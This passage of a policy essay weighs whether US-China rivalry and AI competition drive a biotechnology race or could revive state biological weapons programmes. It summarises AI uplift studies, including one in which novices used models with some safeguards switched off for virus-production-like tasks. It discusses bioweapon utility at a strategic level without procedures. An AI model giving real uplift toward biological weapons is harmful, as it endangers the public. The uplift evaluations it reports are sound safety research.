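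Chinese commentators see the American restrictions as part of a wider campaign. In late October, after the United States blacklisted three Chinese biotechnology companies over alleged forced labour in Xinjiang, Li Yang published *Washington weaponizing blacklist by targeting biotech* (2026) in the state-run China Daily. The commentary places biotechnology next in a series of restricted industries that already included semiconductors, AI and telecommunications equipment. Li has an obvious interest in dismissing the forced-labour allegations, but the sequence he describes is accurate.

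### Biological data

AI has probably changed government policy most on the collection of biological data. AlphaFold depended on the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of protein structures that researchers had determined over decades, mostly one at a time. Such collections were already useful, but a good model can find patterns in them that no person would notice. In the terms of the earlier inequality, data is therefore a complement to AI, worth more to a country with good AI.

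The clearest cases of the US and Chinese governments changing their biotechnology policy because of AI involve data. NSCEB reports that the 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to prepare its biological data for use in AI, and that the Genesis Mission, a presidential order on using AI for science, contains a related instruction. Two bills from March 2026 would extend the idea to other data. The Chinese plan calls for a national data system covering health and other sectors, with rules for using the data to train AI.

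The two sides also show some sign of reacting to each other. The United States has restricted Chinese scientists' access to American biomedical data, and NSCEB says that China is building its own network in response. NSCEB also cites an estimate that up to 80 per cent of Chinese life-science research depends on American datasets, but this figure is very high and comes from a single source. China had opened a national gene bank by 2016, well before these restrictions, so the restrictions added urgency to an existing programme.

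### Three explanations

AI competition appears to explain only part of the race in biotechnology. If it were driving the race, governments would have increased their efforts most in data and automated laboratories, where AI helps most, and would have done so since about 2021, when AlphaFold became widely available. Officials would also cite the rival's AI as a reason. Data policy fits this pattern well. In their 2025 report, the commissioners write that "AI is accelerating us toward this inflection point" and name BioMap, founded by the head of the Chinese technology firm Baidu, as a competitor. But China's trials, funds and contract manufacturers grew for other reasons, and legally binding American measures deal mainly with investment and suppliers.

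The biotechnology race between the United States and China may come from their general rivalry rather than from competition in AI. If so, we would expect both governments to have put biotechnology on the same lists as chips and quantum technology, and to have started before AI was much use to biologists, which is largely what happened. China's list dates from 1986. In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, President Biden issued an order to strengthen American biotechnology and biomanufacturing. Examples from other countries also suggest that the industry does not need an AI race. Denmark has no frontier model but makes some of the world's best-selling drugs for diabetes and obesity, and Britain began collecting health data from half a million volunteers in 2006.

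There may be less of a race in biotechnology than political speeches imply. The United States has largely responded with warnings and bills rather than appropriations, and it has been willing to cut research. But China has built laboratories and factories for decades, and American restrictions can deprive a Chinese company of its American customers even though they cost the Treasury little.

The general rivalry between the United States and China explains most of their competition in biotechnology. AI competition added a new reason to collect biological data and keep it from the other country, and it gave American politicians a commission to copy and investment rules to extend. Without it, the biotechnology commission might have come a few years later or taken another form, though the pandemic would probably have led Congress to do something similar. AI competition mattered even less to the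 BIOSECURE Act, because dependence on suppliers such as WuXi AppTec would have worried Congress anyway. In a 2024 industry survey that the commission cites, 79 per cent of American drug companies relied on Chinese contractors for some part of their manufacturing.

This balance could shift quickly. A few years ago, models could not run a protein design campaign by themselves, and budgets take time to adjust. If either government starts funding automated laboratories on a large scale and cites the other's AI as the reason, the case for spillover will be much stronger.

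### Patients

A race to cure diseases is largely a good thing. Unlike a better Chinese missile, which would make Americans less safe, a better Chinese cancer drug can treat American patients. Competition also gives companies a reason to test more ideas and bring them to market sooner. Michael Jewett, whose Stanford laboratory set the benchmark that GPT-5 beat, told Scientific American that combining AI with automated laboratories is one way to get "lifesaving therapeutics to patients sooner".

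Much of the benefit so far has come from trade between the rivals. Western drug companies have put tens of billions of dollars into Chinese biotechnology to fill gaps in their own research. In January 2026 AstraZeneca, a British-Swedish company, promised to invest $15 billion in China by 2030, the same amount that the American commission wants from its own government over five years. ChinaFile's *Closing the U.S. to Chinese Biotech Would Do Far More Harm* (2022) argues that progress in biotechnology depends more on international collaboration, especially between the United States and China, than progress in other high-tech industries does.

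The commissioners worry about what happens when trade stops. Their report describes a hypothetical case in which Chinese researchers cure cancer and Beijing withholds the drug during a crisis over Taiwan. A country that buys essential medicines from a rival risks losing its supply, but it can reduce that risk by keeping stocks, paying for spare factories or buying from allies. *Allies in Innovation* (Rostoum, 2026) recommends that the United States and Europe pool talent, money and research to keep China from dominating the field.

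Whether patients gain therefore depends on how the governments compete. More research and faster trials would help patients, provided that regulators do not lower safety standards to keep up. Bans and separate databases are more likely to hurt them. A disease that affects one person in 100,000 will appear only about ten times in a databank of a million people, so researchers who study rare diseases need to combine databanks from several countries. Treasury concedes in its proposal that restrictions could lead to "significant public health risks". John Crowley, head of the American industry's trade association, supports policies to compete with China but warned after the proposal came out that "we cannot restrict our way to success". His members would lose business under the rule, but he is right that a ban on investing in Chinese laboratories does not by itself help American ones discover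 drugs.

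## Would AI competition start a biological arms race?

Scientists can use the same equipment, training and often the same microbes to develop a vaccine or a biological weapon. AI now helps with much of the peaceful work, and some analysts fear that it will also revive the weapons programmes that most governments gave up decades ago. In their scenario, one state would start a programme because AI had made the weapons easier to build or more useful, and others would follow because they suspected the first state of having one. Glenn Cross and Seth Carus, who wrote a history of these programmes, think this is highly unlikely.

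Nobody has publicly identified a government that started a biological weapons programme because of AI. But governments hide these programmes so well that a few years without a known case is only weak evidence that none exists.

### The case for a race

The argument usually begins with the concern that AI could make biological weapons easier to develop. According to a Belfer Center report, the AI tools that speed up drug discovery can also reduce the expertise, time and money needed to design or make such a weapon. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, told The Washington Times (2025) in October that building viruses from scratch had become "nothing special" sometime in the past decade, while the rules for working with dangerous microbes had not changed.

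Lower costs would matter little if the weapons remained useless. Armies have had good reason to avoid contagious germs, which can spread back to their own soldiers and civilians. Macartney, writing for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington, thinks genetic modification may overcome this problem by producing limited weapons with more specific targets. This is the most important claim in the case for a race, because it would give armies a reason to want the weapons, but there is little evidence for it. Macartney's example of what AI can do is a program that identified 40,000 possible chemical weapons, which does not show that AI could help produce a disease that an army can control.

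David Malet (2021) and Emma Curran and Nir Eyal (2024), among others, suggest that countries may also adopt biological weapons for fear that their adversaries are doing so, because outsiders cannot tell peaceful work from military work. Cross and Carus are answering this argument. ORF Middle East, a research organisation, also applies the reasoning behind it, known as the security dilemma, to biotechnology.

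Competition over AI could make all this worse. Goldsmith, a specialist in AI governance at the University of Technology Sydney, argues that the United States and China are so intent on winning the AI race that they neglect the risk of freely downloadable models helping a weapons programme. The Belfer Center's report warns about weapons but also says the United States must keep its lead in AI and biotechnology, a combination that might worry Chinese officials.

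American officials already link China's AI to biological weapons. The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) judged that China "probably is capable of using publicly available artificial intelligence" to advance work related to such weapons (quoted in The Maine Wire, 2025). American officials also believe that China's military is using AI in research on germs and toxins that could have military applications, according to The Washington Times (2025). *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, states that China has always stood for the complete prohibition of weapons of mass destruction.

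The American judgement about public AI tools concerns what China could do with them, and any country with good biologists could do the same. Still, it is an example of suspicion about AI reinforcing suspicion about biological weapons.

### Cross and Carus's reply

Cross and Carus describe the argument that AI competition would start a biological arms race as technological determinism, the belief that governments adopt a technology simply because it exists. They think governments adopt weapons for other reasons, few of which favour biological weapons.

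Cross and Carus mainly argue that biological weapons have little military use. Only Japan has used them on a large scale, and the few smaller attacks achieved little or nothing. Most programmes had fewer than 100 staff and never produced an effective weapon. Cross and Carus think this limited usefulness, more than moral disapproval, explains why so few states have such programmes. They add that Covid-19 probably made contagious weapons even less attractive by showing that nobody can control a pandemic. Caves and Carus were a little less confident in an earlier paper, *The Future of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2021), where they wrote that the pandemic might encourage some hostile groups or states, though its overall effect could prove minor.

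Cross and Carus also put more weight on influential scientists than on foreign threats when explaining biological weapons programmes, such as the American one of the 1940s. Most programmes since 1945 have belonged to intelligence and security services that wanted to kill individual opponents, and such programmes give a rival state little reason to build a matching arsenal.

Biological weapons do not suit an arms race as battleships and missiles did. Governments rarely stockpile them, and the larger programmes relied on factories that could fill weapons when war came. A government therefore has no good way to measure whether it is ahead. It also gains no prestige, because it has to keep the programme secret. Secrecy rules out deterrence too, since a government cannot threaten to use a weapon it denies having. The treaty that bans these weapons now has 189 member states.

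Finally, few states seem to want biological weapons. According to Cross and Carus's summary of the State Department's assessment, Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes, Iran still intends to develop biological weapons, and China's activities raise concerns about compliance. Even counting all four, the number of states is less than half its late-1970s peak.

They make an exception for assassinations and other small secret operations, where a weapon that is hard to trace is useful. Pandora Report (2026), a newsletter from George Mason University's biodefence programme, notes that five European governments have blamed the Kremlin for killing the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a toxin. The treaty counts a toxin used this way as a biological weapon, but no government needs its own toxin to protect itself from such a murder.

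### What AI could change

Cross and Carus draw mostly on the history of older weapons, so their conclusion depends on how much of that history AI leaves intact.

| Their premise | Could AI change it? |
|---|---|
| The weapons have little military use | Possibly, if better design made their effects predictable |
| Advisers and bureaucracies start programmes | Not much, though AI gives an adviser a new argument |
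| A secret programme brings no prestige | No |
| Nobody can measure who is ahead | No, and smaller programmes would be even harder to compare |
| Few states have programmes | Yes, if the technical obstacles are what stops the others |

AI would have the greatest effect by making biological weapons more useful, but it also faces its most serious obstacle there. A model learns from data, and nobody has data on how an engineered disease would spread through an enemy's population while sparing everyone else. A government would have to collect that data through tests that could expose the programme or infect its own people. S. A. Norwood, a Cambridge researcher quoted by Cross and Carus, calls the move from design to the physical world "a significant pinch point".

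AI also does not make biological weapons a good response to a rival's biological weapons. A country that fears a biological attack needs vaccines, diagnostic tests and protective equipment, and it can threaten retaliation with other weapons. This seems to be the best reason to doubt that one country's biological weapons programme would lead another to start its own. A state that sees a rival's ICBMs may want its own because they could deter an attack, but a secret stock of biological weapons does not protect anyone.

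The earlier inequality can separate the effect of lower costs from the effect of greater usefulness. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a biological weapon's own value to a state is 1, and that suspicion and general hostility add 1 each. The cost is 5, of which 2 is technical and 3 is the political damage from being caught. The sum is only 3, so the state does not start. If AI halved the technical part, the cost would fall to 4, still more than the sum. But if AI also made the weapon controllable, raising its own value to 2, the sum would reach 4 and the state would start.

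Even leaving AI aside, Cross and Carus's reply has weaknesses. If enthusiastic scientists persuaded governments to work on weapons with no clear use, then the lack of a clear use is a weak safeguard. About two dozen governments started programmes despite it. An adviser today could point to more than most of the earlier enthusiasts could, including real achievements in protein design and a rival's well-equipped laboratories.

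They also play down suspicion more than is justified by their own account. They find little evidence that the security dilemma explains past programmes, but elsewhere in the article they write that fear of an adversary's biological weapons motivated states, especially before the ban took effect in 1975. French and British behaviour between the wars supports the second claim.

The low number of known programmes is weak evidence too, as Cross and Carus partly admit when they write that intelligence agencies are largely unable to detect small secret programmes. American intelligence misjudged even the huge Soviet programme, and it would be less likely to notice fifty people with a good AI model. Governments can also hide bulkier weapons for years. According to Pandora Report, Syria's new government announced in May 2026 that it had found chemical weapons, including more than 50 bombs, that the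 Assad regime had concealed from international inspectors.

Secret biological weapons programmes make it hard to rule out an arms race, but they also make one less likely to develop, because a government cannot match a programme it has not noticed. The danger is that a government will respond to a programme it wrongly believes a rival has, and AI widens the range of programmes it might suspect.

### What the uplift studies found

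Much of the public argument is about terrorists and lone attackers. The evidence comes from studies of uplift, meaning how much an AI model improves a person's ability to do a task compared with other tools.

AI companies took precautions before the evidence was clear. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar step that July, though it said it had no definitive evidence of the danger. In December 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that models made non-experts considerably more likely to write a workable laboratory plan.

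Writing a plan is easier than carrying it out, and many studies test only work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), for example, describes a study that gave 57 beginners multiple-choice questions, short-answer questions and programming tasks. Specialists disagree about how much the difference between planning and carrying out matters. Sceptics say that laboratory work depends on practical skill that people learn from one another. Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey, whom Cross and Carus cite for the opposite view, think others have exaggerated both this obstacle and the companies' safeguards.

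When Cross and Carus wrote in October 2025, they knew of no public study that had tested AI's help in a practical setting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported one four months later. Its 153 participants, who had little or no laboratory experience, had eight weeks to complete five tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best AI models of the time, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Nobody taught the participants how to do the work.

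| | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' and forecasters' prediction for the three core tasks | 27% | 12% |
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the task with the largest apparent benefit | 68.8% | 55.3% |

AI made no detectable difference to the main result. People in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the more technical tasks, and beginners may not have known enough to notice.

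The trial does not show that the models were useless, however. So few people finished that a trial of this size would have missed a doubling in the odds of success nearly two-thirds of the time. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked.

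Both sides can find support in this trial. It provided a fully equipped laboratory and did not require participants to obtain materials, so a real group would have had a harder time. But the models tested are now well over a year old, and their successors are much better at biology. Automated laboratories like the one OpenAI connected to GPT-5 could also make a beginner's lack of manual skill matter less, if the beginner could get access to one. The results reasonably indicate what beginners could do in the summer of 2025, but they are a poor guide to current abilities.

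### From a beginner to a government

Governments can hire virologists, so they do not need AI to train novices. The main obstacles for most state programmes have come later, in producing, testing and delivering a weapon, and in managing that work. Iraq had money and trained staff, but its bombs were badly suited to spreading germs. A study of beginners in a laboratory provides very little evidence about these problems.

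It may even underestimate what AI offers a state. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts benefit more than beginners because they can ask precise questions and recognise wrong answers. If so, a model that barely helps a student could save an experienced team months of work. No public study has measured this for a weapons programme.

AI that helps individuals make biological weapons could still affect governments indirectly. If a small team can do work that once required a large institute, a poorer state could afford a weapons programme and a richer one could hide its programme more easily. And if governments fear terrorists with AI, they will spend more on biodefence, which other governments may mistake for weapons work.

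Even if AI helped revive state programmes, the competition over AI would be only partly responsible. The State Department's comment about China concerned publicly available tools, most of which companies and universities would have developed without a race between governments. American officials most directly accuse Russia and North Korea of having biological weapons programmes, and neither country is a leader in AI. Official interest in biology as a weapon also came before the current AI race. In 2016, American intelligence agencies named genome editing as a potential weapon of mass destruction, and a 2020 Chinese military textbook called biotechnology new territory for national security.

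### When defence looks like attack

Biodefence is probably the most likely route from AI to a biological race, because governments can expand it openly and with good reason. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (July 2026) added AI to the technologies the commission wants the United States to invest in. Its recommendations include disease surveillance, new medicines, better ways to trace an attack and tests of what AI models can do. The title refers to the Moon race and the subtitle to winning "the race against biological threats", though the opponent here is disease rather than another country.

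Disease surveillance and diagnostic tests should not worry anyone. A rival is harder to reassure about research on how an attacker might use AI, because a laboratory that studies this properly will learn how to do it. Henry Stimson acknowledged the same about germ research in 1942.

Cross and Carus think that some advocates of biodefence make the problem worse by treating natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks as one enormous threat. *Deterrence of Biotechnological Threats* (2026), a paper from an American defence institute, groups them similarly. There is a practical case for this, because a disease requires the same vaccines and hospitals whatever its origin. But a foreign government may notice only that the defence establishment has taken an interest in epidemics.

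Americans view Russian laboratories with similar suspicion. Pandora Report describes a new high-security laboratory at a Russian military virology centre as part of Russia's effort to modernise its weapons programmes. That may be right, given the Soviet record, but scientists also need such laboratories to develop vaccines.

Russia's accusations against the United States are the nearest thing to a test of whether suspicion would start a race. For years the American government has paid to make laboratories in former Soviet countries safer and better at detecting disease. Russia says that some of them worked on weapons, and it used this claim to help justify its invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The funding was no secret, and the Pentagon disclosed in March 2022 that it had supported 46 Ukrainian sites with about $200 million (Reason, *Tulsi Gabbard's not-so-shocking revelation of U.S.-funded veterinary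 biolabs in Ukraine*, 2026).

On 12 June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the departing US director of national intelligence, made claims that helped the Russian story. She announced that the United States had funded more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries, that powerful people had covered this up, and that some of the laboratories had done dangerous research (ODNI, *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program*, 2026). She did not accuse the laboratories of making weapons. *The head of US intelligence has been pushing misinformation about Ukrainian 'biolabs'* (Raymond, 2026) found that the documents she released mentioned neither the 120 laboratories nor the dangerous research. According to The Kyiv Independent's *Tulsi Gabbard's last pass to Russia*, one slide contained an American warning that Russia would spread false stories about such laboratories. Russian state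 media enthusiastically promoted the release.

Cross and Carus find no evidence that a decade of these accusations has led any country to develop biological weapons, and no such programme has come to light since Gabbard's announcement. This supports their view only weakly, because most governments not allied with Russia did not believe the accusations and so saw no threat to respond to. A government would find it much harder to dismiss a report from its own intelligence service about a rival with excellent AI and a large biotechnology industry.

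The test also leaves out Russia, the country most likely to respond. If Russian leaders believe even part of what they say about American laboratories, they could expand the biological weapons programme that American officials think Russia already has, and outsiders might not find out for decades. Suspicion can also do great harm without starting a biological arms race, as it did when Russia used these stories about the laboratories to justify a war.

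Inspections would help, but the Biological Weapons Convention still has none, and SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, reports that talks on strengthening it were deadlocked over procedure at the end of 2025. Annett, Giordano and Melley (2026), in *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention*, think AI could help analysts look for violations if people make the final judgement. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* warns that a violator could adapt the same software to avoid detection. Visits by foreign scientists are a more modest measure. One such visit persuaded Ken Alibek that the United States no longer had a biological weapons program, but the program had ended more than twenty years earlier.
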